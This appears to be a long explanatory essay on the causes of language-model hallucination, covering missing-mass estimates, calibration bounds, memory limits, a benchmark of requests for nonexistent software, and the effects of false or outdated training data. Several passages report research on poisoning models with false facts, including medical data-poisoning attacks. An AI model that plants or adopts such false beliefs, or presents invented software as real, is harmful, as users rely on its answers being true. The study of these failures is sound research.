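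Undecidability is a property of infinite families of questions, so no single message is undecidable, not even one that asks whether a particular program halts. Even accurate topic labels therefore can't separate decidable messages from undecidable ones, and a small share of programming use wouldn't show that undecidable questions are rare.

These categories also don't measure difficulty. Under programming, one person may ask whether a loop that counts to ten will stop, and another may ask the same about a program that has puzzled experts for years. Practical guidance can also include hard problems, such as choosing which of 50 items to pack so that a suitcase weighs exactly 23 kilograms, a version of subset sum.

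A topic's share of a chatbot's messages limits how much it can add to the error mass. If programming is 5 per cent of the messages, mistakes about programs can't add more than 0.05. The actual contribution could be anywhere from zero to that limit, and finding it requires checking the chatbot's answers.

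## Rare facts and limited memory

A birthday is one of 366 dates, so no limit on computation prevents a language model from giving it correctly. The model can still get it wrong because the date was missing from its training data or because it didn't retain the date. Unlike the diagonal argument, the theory of these errors gives estimates of how often they occur.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

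The memoriser in the positive theorem makes errors only on questions that are missing from its training data, so its error mass is at most the total probability of those questions, called the missing mass. The airline can estimate the missing mass from the questions it has received exactly once, although it can't add up the probabilities of questions it has never received.

Suppose its first ten messages include four about baggage, two about refunds, and one each about seats, cellos, cats and wheelchairs. Four of the ten messages are the only ones on their topic, so the *Good–Turing estimate* of the missing mass is 4/10. The next message therefore has roughly a 40 per cent chance of raising a new topic. I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

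We can see why it works by removing one of the ten messages and checking whether its topic appears among the other nine. The topic is missing only if it occurred once. Repeating this for each message gives four missing topics in ten trials. The number of topics seen once indicates how many other rare topics the memoriser hasn't seen. The topics seen once needn't cause errors themselves, since the memoriser has stored their answers.

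Ten messages are too few for a reliable estimate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives an error bound that becomes useful for large samples. With a million independent messages, the estimate is within 0.6 percentage points of the true missing mass with 99 per cent probability.

More data reduces the missing mass, but sometimes very slowly. Suppose that the j-th most common question has a probability proportional to $j^{-a}$, where a is greater than 1. After m messages, the airline has probably seen most questions with a probability well above 1/m and missed most of those well below it. The boundary is at about $j = m^{1/a}$, so the missing mass is roughly proportional to

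$$\sum_{j > m^{1/a}} j^{-a} \ \approx\ \frac{(m^{1/a})^{1-a}}{a-1} \ \propto\ m^{-(1-1/a)}.$$

For a = 2, the missing mass shrinks like $m^{-1/2}$, so reducing it tenfold takes about 100 times as much data. For a = 1.1, it shrinks like $m^{-1/11}$, and the same reduction takes about $10^{11}$ times as much. The table gives the expected missing mass in both cases.

| Messages collected | a = 2 | a = 1.1 |
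|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.69% | 48% |
| 1 million | 0.069% | 32% |
| 100 million | 0.0069% | 21% |

Kalai and Vempala mention that under such power laws, a constant fraction of entities often appears exactly once, however large the dataset. This is a fraction of the distinct entities, whereas the Good–Turing estimate is a fraction of all training items. For a = 2, about half of the distinct questions appear only once at any large sample size, but their share of the messages shrinks as the sample grows.

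### Why calibrated models invent facts

A learner that recognises patterns can answer many questions it has never seen, so its error mass can be far below the missing mass. For example, a model that has learned how to compare numbers can tell that 17 < 252395 without having seen that inequality. But recognising patterns doesn't help with facts that follow none. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence reporting that a woman named Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A model can't work this out from what other people ate.

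They call an arbitrary piece of information of the first kind a *factoid*, which may be true or false. Their theorem applies to models that generate documents without a prompt and are *calibrated*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain. Similarly, if a calibrated language model generates each of a group of factoids with a probability of one in a million, those factoids must appear in real text with an average probability of about one in a million.

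The theorem assumes ideal training data. The n training documents are independent samples from the same text distribution used to measure calibration, and each contains at most one factoid, which is always true. False factoids must greatly outnumber true ones. The training data must also give no reason to consider one unseen factoid more likely than another. This last assumption fails for someone who eats the same lunch every day, because a model could learn the habit.

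Let $\widehat{MF}$ be the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n. With at least 99 per cent probability,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ \ge\ \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{true factoids}|}{|\text{false factoids}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Suppose there are ten million documents, half of them contain a fact found nowhere else in the data, and there are 100,000 false factoids for every true one. A perfectly calibrated model must then generate a false factoid at least 49 per cent of the time.

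The bound holds because a calibrated model has to give unseen factoids, taken together, nearly as much probability as they have in real text. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false, and almost all of them are false, so almost all of that probability goes to falsehoods. The bound is close to the best possible. Kalai and Vempala describe a nearly calibrated learner that memorises its data and otherwise guesses, and whose hallucination rate never exceeds $\widehat{MF}$.

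Despite their paper's title, they say the result doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A model that always outputs "yay" never states a falsehood, but it is badly calibrated, so the miscalibration term cancels the bound.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that in this framework, a statement counts as a fact if the distribution of documents gives it a positive probability. If the documents are Wikipedia articles, a true statement that isn't in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala say they chose this definition for simplicity and that their results would hold without it.

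The bound also doesn't depend on a difference between the training data and the text the model is meant to imitate, since both come from the same distribution. So it applies even when the training data is as clean as the qualified data that Suzuki and colleagues assume. Kalai and Vempala discuss unusual prompts as a separate source of errors, such as a request to name "The 15 Elves of San Salami", who don't exist.

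The bound is nevertheless consistent with their positive theorem, because it depends on facts that appear only once. If the distribution stays fixed, more data means more repetition, so the share of facts seen once eventually approaches zero, and so does the bound. A power law over a finite set of facts in random order is one example that satisfies Kalai and Vempala's assumptions. If the set is large enough, the figures in the table also approximate the minimum hallucination rate of a calibrated model under these power laws. For a = 2, the rate is soon negligible, but for a = 1.1, it is still about 21 per cent after 100 million documents.

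### From judging statements to generating them

The 2025 OpenAI paper that opens with the birthday example extends the bound to chatbots that answer questions and can reply that they don't know. Nature published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The main idea is that a model that generates only valid statements must, in effect, be able to tell them from invalid ones.

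They make this precise with a classification test called "Is-It-Valid". Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Half of the test statements come from the training distribution, which contains only valid ones, and the other half are random members of E. Any language model can take this test if we let it label a statement valid whenever it would generate that statement with a probability above 1/|E|. For every language model,

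$$\text{err} \ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test statements that it labels wrongly. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it labels valid and the total the training distribution gives to the same statements.

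The proof considers the two kinds of wrong label separately. If the model labels an error valid, it generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|. The error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. If the model labels valid statements as errors, it gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|. Calibration requires all the statements in that range to have about as much total probability as they have in the training distribution. At most |V| of them are valid, so the valid ones take up at most |V|/|E| of this total, and the rest goes to errors.

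For example, suppose a model generates statements about the birthdays of 1,000 equally prominent people, ignoring leap years. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. The model always gives the right date for 800 of the people and gives all 365 dates equal probability for the other 200. It generates an error about 19.9 per cent of the time. In the test, it labels the valid statements about those 200 people as errors and labels everything else correctly, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.1. The model is calibrated, so δ is zero, and the formula gives a minimum error rate of 19.7 per cent.

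Now suppose the model states only the 800 birthdays it knows, so it never errs. It gives those statements a total probability of 1, but they make up only 0.8 of the training distribution. So δ is 0.2, and the bound falls below zero.

*Base models*, which have only been through pretraining, usually resemble the first of these two models. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts a model to give high probability to the text in its training data. OpenAI shows that if δ were not zero, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the fit. Pretraining should therefore make δ small in any model flexible enough to be rescaled this way. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the base model was well calibrated, and later training made it less so.

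For arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, the result again depends on the Good–Turing estimate. Let sr be the share of the N training examples that are the only one to answer their question. "I don't know" doesn't count as an answer. If $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to question c, then with at least 99 per cent probability,

$$\text{err} \ \ge\ \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

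The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves this by treating the answers to unseen questions as if they were chosen at random after training. The timing makes no difference to the model because those answers were not in its training data, so its labels for unseen questions can be no better than coin tosses on average. The argument is similar to the no-free-lunch theorem.

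Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. This is approximate, since with perfect calibration the formula gives a minimum of about 18 per cent for 100 million training examples and only about 8 per cent for one million. The share of facts that appear once must be measured over training examples, not people. If ten people's birthdays appear once each and one celebrity's appears 990 times, ten of the eleven people appear only once, but sr, their share of the examples, is just 1 per cent.

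The theory fits the observation that models rarely get country capitals wrong. Capitals appear many times in training data, so the bound gives no reason to expect errors about them. The theory doesn't explain invented references, which have been a notorious problem. Most references should appear more than once in training data, because authors publicise their work on web pages, CVs and publication lists. Kalai and Vempala, as well as Kalai and colleagues, suggest that these errors come from limitations of the models themselves.

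The classification test also covers models too crude for their task. A *trigram* model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If the sentence begins with "He" half the time, the model is wrong at least half the time, however much data it has. Counting letters is difficult for a related reason. Language models process text as tokens, not letters. OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and every answer was 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out first and correctly counted one D.

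OpenAI lists computational hardness as just one further cause of errors, along with unfamiliar prompts and false statements in the training data. It concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that answered questions using a database and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. OpenAI says that later training should ideally remove the errors that pretraining causes but doesn't fully succeed, largely because of tests that reward guessing.

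### Facts that do not fit in memory

Unlike the memoriser, a real model has a fixed number of parameters. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) study what happens when a model's memory is too small for all the facts in its training data. They treat every claim outside that data as false, so the model only has to recognise the facts it was trained on, without guessing about others.

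Suppose the imaginary airline has issued 10,000 vouchers with random 13-digit codes, and a chatbot has to recognise valid codes. There are $10^{13}$ possible codes, and storing the list of valid codes exactly takes about 31 bits per voucher. If the chatbot has only 20 bits per voucher, it can't store the list exactly, but it can still accept every valid code if it also accepts some invalid ones. Computer scientists call a data structure that works this way a *filter*.

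A filter that accepts every valid code and a fraction ε of the invalid ones needs at least about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits per valid code. With 20 bits per code, it accepts at best about one invalid code in a million, so it would almost always reject a random code typed by a customer. But there are $10^{13}$ possible codes, so it would still accept about ten million invalid ones, roughly a thousand times the number of vouchers. If the chatbot made up codes by choosing at random from those the filter accepts, about 99.9 per cent of them would be invalid.

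Guo and Li generalise this to models that give each claim a confidence between 0 and 1. Let $\mu_K$ be the distribution of the model's confidence on facts and $\mu_N$ its distribution on false claims. When facts are a tiny share of all plausible claims, the minimum memory per fact is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N) = \sum_x \mu_K(x)\,\log_2 \frac{\mu_K(x)}{\mu_N(x)}.$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ. A model that treats facts and falsehoods very differently needs a lot of memory. The voucher filter's confidence is always 1 on valid codes and is 1 on a fraction ε of invalid ones, so the formula again gives $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. Information theorists call a result that relates memory to error a *rate-distortion theorem*.

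A model with too little memory could also store only some of the facts. With 20 bits per voucher, the chatbot could store about 6,200 of the 10,000 codes exactly and reject everything else. It would then accept no invalid codes but turn away 38 per cent of the customers with valid vouchers. Whether this is better than accepting one invalid code in a million depends on how we score the errors.

Guo and Li use *log loss*, a standard penalty in training. If a model gives a true claim confidence x, the penalty is −ln x, which is about 0.1 at a confidence of 0.9, about 4.6 at 0.01, and infinite at zero. For a false claim, the penalty is −ln(1 − x). They prove that, with limited memory, the best strategy under log loss is to give the same high confidence to every fact and a small fraction of the false claims, and zero confidence to all other false claims. With b bits of memory per fact, that fraction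 is $2^{-b}$. No confidence threshold can therefore separate the facts from the false claims in that fraction.

They also conclude that a model that accepts no false claims must either reject everything or have unlimited memory. This is true in the limit, as false claims come to outnumber facts without bound, but not for any finite set of claims. The chatbot that stores 6,200 codes is a counterexample. The theorem explains why accepting falsehoods can be an efficient use of memory under a common measure of error, but the airline could choose a measure that favours forgetting.

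To test the theory, Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As predicted, the models gave some false strings about as much confidence as the true ones. Their divergence was only about 12 per cent above the theoretical minimum for the errors they made. In a second experiment, Guo and Li fine-tuned a pretrained model with two billion parameters on 10,000 random numbers or real book numbers (ISBNs). The divergence was 14 to 22 per cent above the minimum. Pretraining made learning faster but didn't noticeably improve the trade-off between memory and errors.

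The models in these experiments only had to recognise random strings, so we can't infer from the results how often a chatbot will invent references. But limited memory could explain some invented references that missing mass can't, because a model may have seen a title many times and still have too little memory to distinguish it from similar false ones. Guo and Li argue that language, reasoning and random facts all compete for a model's memory, and that random facts tend to get less of it because they reduce the training loss less. This is also a reason to give the model a database, which stores the facts outside its parameters.

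### Requests for software that does not exist

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, September 2026) presents a benchmark that allows a rough comparison between questions about theoretical limits and questions about what exists. It has 270 programming requests that are nearly all impossible to satisfy as stated. One theoretically impossible request was for a program that counts the distinct items in a stream exactly, using a fixed amount of memory however many there are. Another group of requests named plausible software that doesn't exist, such as the JavaScript package express-fastrouter. A smaller group included misspelled package names and modified versions of classic problems. The benchmark also has another 91 similar requests that can be satisfied, to catch models that refuse everything.

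They gave all 361 requests to 17 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, ranging in size from 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the replies and agreed with human labels on 94 per cent of a sample of 138. A reply to an impossible request counted as a hallucination if it contained invented software or claims, even if it also warned that the request might be impossible. The table gives the share of hallucinated replies by model size. The last column covers only the nonexistent software that would belong to npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, or to its Rust equivalent.

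| Parameters | Models | Theoretically impossible | Plausible but nonexistent | npm and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 4 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 14 to 32 billion | 8 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

Dasu and colleagues conclude that larger models learn to recognise what is impossible but not what doesn't exist. The overall pattern supports them, but size may not be the cause. The four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024, and the five largest from 2025 and 2026, so the larger models may also have had better training. The clearest comparison is between two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, which differ mainly in size. The larger version, with about six times as many parameters, had a rate of 0.26 on theoretical impossibilities, compared with 0.30 for the smaller one, and 0.80 on nonexistent software, compared with 0.79. One exception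 to the overall pattern is MiniMax-M3, which has 428 billion parameters but had a rate of only 0.31 on nonexistent software.

To respond correctly to a request for something theoretically impossible, a model only has to recognise a known result and say that the request can't be met. It doesn't have to solve an unsolvable problem, so errors on these requests are not evidence of the limits in the diagonal argument. The category also includes requests for algorithms with invented names, which have more in common with requests for nonexistent packages than with theorems.

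Nonexistent packages fit the explanations based on rare facts and limited memory better. A package name usually follows no rule that would reveal whether anyone has published it, and the model has to distinguish real names from a huge number of plausible fictional ones. Models were much better at spotting a visible flaw, accepting a misspelled package name 14 per cent of the time but a correctly spelled fictional npm package 94 per cent of the time.

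Still, the benchmark can't establish that rare facts or limited memory caused these errors. Dasu and colleagues didn't measure how often real packages appeared in each model's training data or how much of the model's memory they took up. In 19 per cent of all hallucinations, the model's output included a warning that something might be wrong, followed by the code anyway, so lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The hallucination rate also varied with the wording of the request. It was 64 per cent for requests for internal documentation, but 43 or 44 per cent for casual questions and requests from someone learning the language.

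Dasu and colleagues chose the requests to provoke errors, so the rates also don't show which cause produces the most errors in everyday use. On the solvable requests, the models hallucinated only 5 per cent of the time. To find out which cause is most common in its own coding assistant, a company would have to collect errors from real use and trace each one to its cause.

Some errors can be prevented without knowing their cause. Dasu and colleagues recommend checking package names against the official registries, which would catch an attempt to install express-fastrouter. The check would miss the 18 per cent of hallucinations about nonexistent software in which the code used only real packages. That code could run, but the model falsely presented it as the software the user had asked for.

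## Training data that is correct and matches the prompts in use

The guarantee that Suzuki and colleagues prove for the memoriser assumes qualified data, meaning that the inputs are drawn independently from the distribution in use and the answers are acceptable. Real training data contains wrong answers, and people ask questions that it doesn't cover. The effect on the error mass depends on whether the wrong answers agree with one another and on how far the questions in use differ from those in training.

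### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

Suzuki and colleagues remark that their argument essentially still works if the most frequent answer to each input is acceptable, but they leave out the details. Suppose that staff at the imaginary airline write "Yes" or "No" beside "Can I bring a guitar?", and that each copy is wrong 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A learner that returns the majority answer from 11 copies errs only if at least six of them are wrong, which has a probability of

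$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, 0.3^k\, 0.7^{11-k} \ \approx\ 0.078.$$

Now suppose many of the staff share a misconception about guitars, so 60 per cent of copies give the same wrong answer. The table shows the probability that the majority is wrong in each case.

| Copies of the question | 30% of copies wrong | 60% of copies wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 75% |
| 101 | 0.001% | 98% |

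More data removes the random mistakes and makes the shared one nearly certain.

The Rote Memorizer in the published proof doesn't benefit from extra copies of a question, because it keeps only the last answer it saw. If 30 per cent of the copies are wrong, it errs 30 per cent of the time regardless of the number of copies. To use the remark, we have to replace the Rote Memorizer with a learner that counts answers, like the textbook's Memorize. The amount of data this learner needs depends on how much more often the acceptable answer appears than any wrong one. If 49 per cent of the copies are wrong, it needs about 13,500 copies of that one question for the majority answer to be right 99 per cent of the time. So no single training set size is enough for every ground truth unless we also assume a minimum difference in how often the answers appear.

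With more than two possible answers, an acceptable one can be the most common without a majority. If 40 per cent of copies give the right baggage fee and the rest are scattered over 60 different wrong amounts, the right fee is still easily the most common. Differences in wording can instead make a wrong answer the most common. If 60 per cent of copies are right but split evenly between "Two", "Two bags" and "You may check in two bags", while the other 40 per cent all give "One", the most common string is "One", although most of the staff knew the rule.

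The calculation also assumes that the copies are independent. If all 11 come from the same template, they are either all correct or all wrong, and the probability of error is still 30 per cent.

A mistake rate of 30 per cent is plausible for data written by a language model. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) describes a check of 40 such training answers, of which 11 contained a clearly false claim, or 16 if less certain cases are included. A single language model judged the answers, and the paper calls the result only indicative. When one model writes all the answers, its mistakes may repeat across them, so a majority vote could be less useful than the table suggests.

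### Experiments with false training data

To find out how language models respond to mistakes in their training data, researchers deliberately train them on false text and compare them with models trained on clean text. Alber and colleagues did this for medicine in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025). Their study used blinded clinical review to judge the harm in the passages the models generated (Tian and Rizoiu, *Misinformation Without Triggers*, 2026).

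In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the training of Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on passages about 52 questions with well-established answers. Each question also had a plausible false answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France. Churina and colleagues varied the share of passages that gave the false answer, and wrote the passages in the style of news reports, forum posts and other texts. When 10 per cent of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent, they gave it 27 to 33 per cent of the time, and at 90 per cent or more, over 55 per cent of the time. At every share tested, between a quarter and a third of the replies matched neither answer.

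A majority vote would always have given the true answer when 10 per cent of the copies were false, and the false answer when 90 per cent were. The models changed more gradually, perhaps partly because their original training data included the true answers. Answers to individual questions, though, often switched suddenly from true to false after a long period with little change.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch to remove the influence of earlier training. Each mathematical problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The mistakes were random in one dataset, while in another they all came from one false rule per type of problem. A model with 86 million parameters solved 52.8 per cent of 500 test problems after training with random mistakes, but 35.5 per cent after training with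 the false rules.

Part of this gap arises because random mistakes spread probability over many different wrong solutions, as with the baggage fees. Krestnikov therefore compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of every wrong solution that his error generator could produce. A model that reproduced the training frequencies would give the correct solution 50 per cent of the combined probability. The 86-million-parameter model gave it 59 per cent after training with random mistakes and 49 per cent after training with the false rules. So the model still modestly favoured correct solutions over random mistakes, but not over a consistent error. Three smaller models did not favour correct solutions on this dataset even when the mistakes were random.

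When the false rules were also more common than the correct ones, the models favoured them. They preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of direct comparisons when 60 per cent of the training solutions were false, and in 90 per cent when 80 per cent were false.

Mistakes don't have to be identical to have this effect. In another test with larger models, the size of the mistake varied between problems but depended on a digit in the question, so a model could learn to predict it. The correct solution's share was about 44 per cent, compared with 55 to 57 per cent for random mistakes. Krestnikov could not tell whether the models had moved towards the false pattern or only become less sure of the correct one. In one exception, the models preferred the correct solution to a false rule that affected only the first multiplication in a problem. His models are far smaller than commercial ones and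 nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics, so the figures may not carry over to facts about the world.

Repeating a false fact in training data makes a model more likely to accept it, even when the data contains no competing true copies. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 40 false facts accepted them 8 per cent of the time with one document per fact, 28 per cent with 100 and 32 per cent with 500. According to *Believe It or Not* (2025), models typically adopted false facts only after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and less plausible facts needed more. The studies used different tests, so we can't combine their figures into a single threshold. Repetition also helps models learn true facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact occurs in the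 training data strongly predicts whether a model will recall it.

### How false statements affect other answers

A wrong training answer causes the memoriser to err only on the question paired with that answer. In a model that uses the same fact to answer many questions, a wrong training answer about that fact can cause errors on all of them, and the errors may differ from question to question.

Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", repeated 1,000 times for each country, and trained matching control models on true statements. In direct comparisons, the models trained on false statements chose the false capital over the true one at least 95.8 per cent of the time. Each model also played a guessing game with eight city cards. It answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities,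 and a fixed rule used the answers to pick a card. The false training raised the share of games that ended on the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

The false capital therefore affected the game much less often than the answers to direct questions suggested. But false training also caused errors that do not show up in a count of false capitals. One model, Gemma-2-9B, picked the right card in 88.1 per cent of games after true training and 61.7 per cent after false training. The false capital accounted for only 10.3 points of this 26.4-point fall. When some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the rule can lead to a third city that never appeared in a false statement.

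Their second experiment used real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The police had reported legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom they had charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on text that included 100 passages from such posts (1.76 per cent of the total) and asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. The claim about arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so searching for that number would have missed the other eight.

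Adding correct data later may not undo the damage. In one test with the capitals, researchers trained models on false statements in place of the true ones, then trained them on the true ones. Afterwards, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4 per cent of direct comparisons but won only 10.8 per cent of games, less than the 12.5 per cent expected from picking cards at random. Models that had never seen the false statements won 88.4 per cent after the same extra training, and models that had first seen the false statements alongside the true ones won 82.7 per cent. These tests show that correction can fail, but they covered too few models, with only three runs each, to estimate how often.

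### Correct examples that reduce accuracy

An extra correct example never harms the memoriser, but fine-tuning a real model on correct text can make it less accurate.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares fine-tuning a model on verified text, such as the openings of Wikipedia biographies, with fine-tuning it on text it had generated itself, filtered to remove doubtful claims. The filter was a small classifier that used the model's internal activations to predict whether each claim was true. The researchers then asked for biographies of people who were not in the fine-tuning data and checked each claim against Wikipedia.

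Fine-tuning a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters on the verified text raised its share of correct claims from 29.6 to 54.9 per cent. Using the filtered text instead raised the share to 76.6 per cent, although that text was less accurate than the verified text. For summaries of books and films, a Llama 2 model's share of correct claims was 47.4 per cent before fine-tuning, 25.8 per cent after the verified text and 59.2 per cent after the filtered text.

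The tuned models may have improved on the original Mistral model partly because their biographies were shorter, with about ten claims each compared with about 63. Length can't explain the difference between the two tuned versions, which made about the same number of claims and refused to answer about equally often. That difference more likely arose because the verified text contained facts the model hadn't already learned. Earlier studies found that fine-tuning on correct but unfamiliar facts can reduce accuracy. Such examples may train a model to supply specific details whether or not it has learned them.

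These results are consistent with the positive theorem, which shows that acceptable answers in the training data are enough for a memoriser, a learner that answers only from stored examples. They are not enough for every training method.

### Answers that go out of date

Suzuki and colleagues assume a single ground truth that does not change over time. Suppose the airline cuts its free allowance from two bags to one, and the training data contains 10,000 earlier examples with the answer "Two". These were correct when the staff wrote them but are now all wrong in the same way. A learner that gives the most common answer will continue to reply "Two" until it has more than 10,000 new examples with the answer "One".

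The Rote Memorizer does better here because a single new example replaces the old answer, as long as the examples arrive in date order. But the same rule makes it vulnerable to random mistakes, since one incorrect new example also overrides 10,000 correct ones. The answers alone don't show whether a single disagreement is a new policy or a mistake.

Putting the date in the prompt would keep the ground truth fixed, because the right answer to "How many bags can I check in on 3 March 2026?" never changes once that day's policy is settled. But each day would then bring new prompts that the memoriser has never stored. The training answers would all be acceptable again, but the training inputs would no longer match the inputs in use.

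A real model can generalise from one date to the next, but it can't infer a policy change made after its training ended. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* notes that models often don't detect the limits of their knowledge, and so give confident answers on topics where the facts have since changed. Giving the chatbot the current rulebook avoids this problem if someone keeps it up to date.

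### Questions that the training data underrepresents

Even with perfect answers, a model can have a low error mass in training and a high one in use. Let μ be the distribution of inputs in training, ν the distribution in use, and E the error set of the trained model. The *total variation distance* between μ and ν is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of inputs:

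$$d(\mu,\nu) \ =\ \max_A |\mu(A) - \nu(A)| \ =\ \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_s |\mu(s) - \nu(s)|.$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. The error set is one of the sets A in the definition, so

$$\nu(E) \ =\ \mu(E) + \big(\nu(E) - \mu(E)\big) \ \le\ \mu(E) + d(\mu,\nu).$$

The error mass in use is therefore at most the error mass in training plus the total variation distance.

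Suppose that cancelled flights are the topic of 1 per cent of the airline's training prompts, and that its chatbot gets half of those prompts wrong but only 0.1 per cent of all others. Its error mass in training is

$$0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.001 \ \approx\ 0.006,$$

or 0.6 per cent. Then a storm closes several airports, and 60 per cent of messages are about cancelled flights. If nothing else about the messages changes, the error mass becomes

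$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.001 \ \approx\ 0.30.$$

The chatbot is the same, but it is now wrong about 50 times as often, and on the day when passengers most need it.

The total variation distance in this example is 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.59, so the bound allows an error mass of almost 60 per cent. The true figure is half of that because the chatbot answers half of the questions about cancelled flights correctly. If it got all of them wrong and made no other errors, its error mass would rise from 1 to 60 per cent, which is the maximum the bound allows.

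Another bound is often more useful. If no input is more than c times as common in use as in training, the error mass can't grow by more than a factor of c. In the storm c is 60, so the error mass of 0.6 per cent on ordinary days can grow to at most 36 per cent, which is much closer to the actual 30 per cent than the previous bound. The airline can also use this bound to prepare for a storm without collecting data during one. If the error mass on ordinary days is below one sixtieth of 1 per cent, it will stay below 1 per cent during the storm. The memoriser can reach that target with enough data from ordinary days.

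More data from the same source doesn't help the memoriser with questions that never occur there. If passengers start writing in Spanish and the training data is all in English, the total variation distance is 1 and both bounds are useless. This is reasonable for the memoriser, which would return only blanks. A model that can apply English training examples to Spanish questions may still do well, but neither bound can account for this, because both treat all strings as unrelated.

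The airline can't measure the distance directly either, because most long messages occur only once. It can compare how often each topic comes up in the training data and in use, but this gives only a lower limit on the true distance. A large difference in topic shares proves a mismatch, but the shares could be identical even if what passengers ask within each topic has changed.

The theorem also requires independent training inputs. If the airline takes its 10,000 training messages from the afternoon of the storm, they may include hardly any questions about cellos or school-holiday fares, and another 10,000 from the same afternoon would add little. The calculation that 45 messages were enough for the airline with four questions relied on each message being drawn independently from the whole year's traffic.

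Suzuki and colleagues treat mismatch between the training data and the prompts in use as outside their scope. They cite Kalai and Vempala's theorem as a result about such mismatch, but the theorem doesn't depend on it.

### Accuracy across subjects, wordings and evidence

In practice, a model's error rate can vary widely between subjects. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) gave six models 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic and professional knowledge. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions to describe important people or things indirectly instead of naming them. The table gives the average accuracy of the six models.

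| Subject | Original wording | Indirect wording |
|---|---|---|
| History | 82% | 80% |
| Biology | 79% | 71% |
| Computer science | 68% | 54% |
| Law | 64% | 44% |
| Ethics | 62% | 42% |
| Mathematics | 42% | 37% |

On these figures, someone who asked only about mathematics would get more than three times as many errors as someone who asked only about history. Rewording the questions also had a much larger effect in law and ethics than in history. Reddy and Karmakar suggest that the models had seen many of the test questions during training and relied partly on familiar wording. If so, a score on the original questions measures accuracy on prompts close to the training distribution, and users who phrase their questions differently will get more errors.

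The exact figures may not be reliable. Each subject had only about 17 questions, so one question changes a model's score in that subject by about six points. The average accuracy on the original wording is 61.5 per cent in the breakdown by model but 66.0 per cent in the breakdown by subject, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. One model, DeepSeek-R1, scored only 29 per cent on the original questions, barely better than guessing among four options, possibly because the test recorded its answers incorrectly. Any mistakes GPT-4o made in rewriting the questions would also have lowered the models' scores.

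Changing the material that accompanies a question can have an even larger effect. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) describes tests in which models judged claims from supplied evidence. On English claims, a Llama model was right 80 per cent of the time with sound evidence. Its accuracy fell to 56 per cent when the researchers removed selected evidence, and to 22 per cent when they made misleading edits instead. Heavier editing lowered it to 17 per cent.

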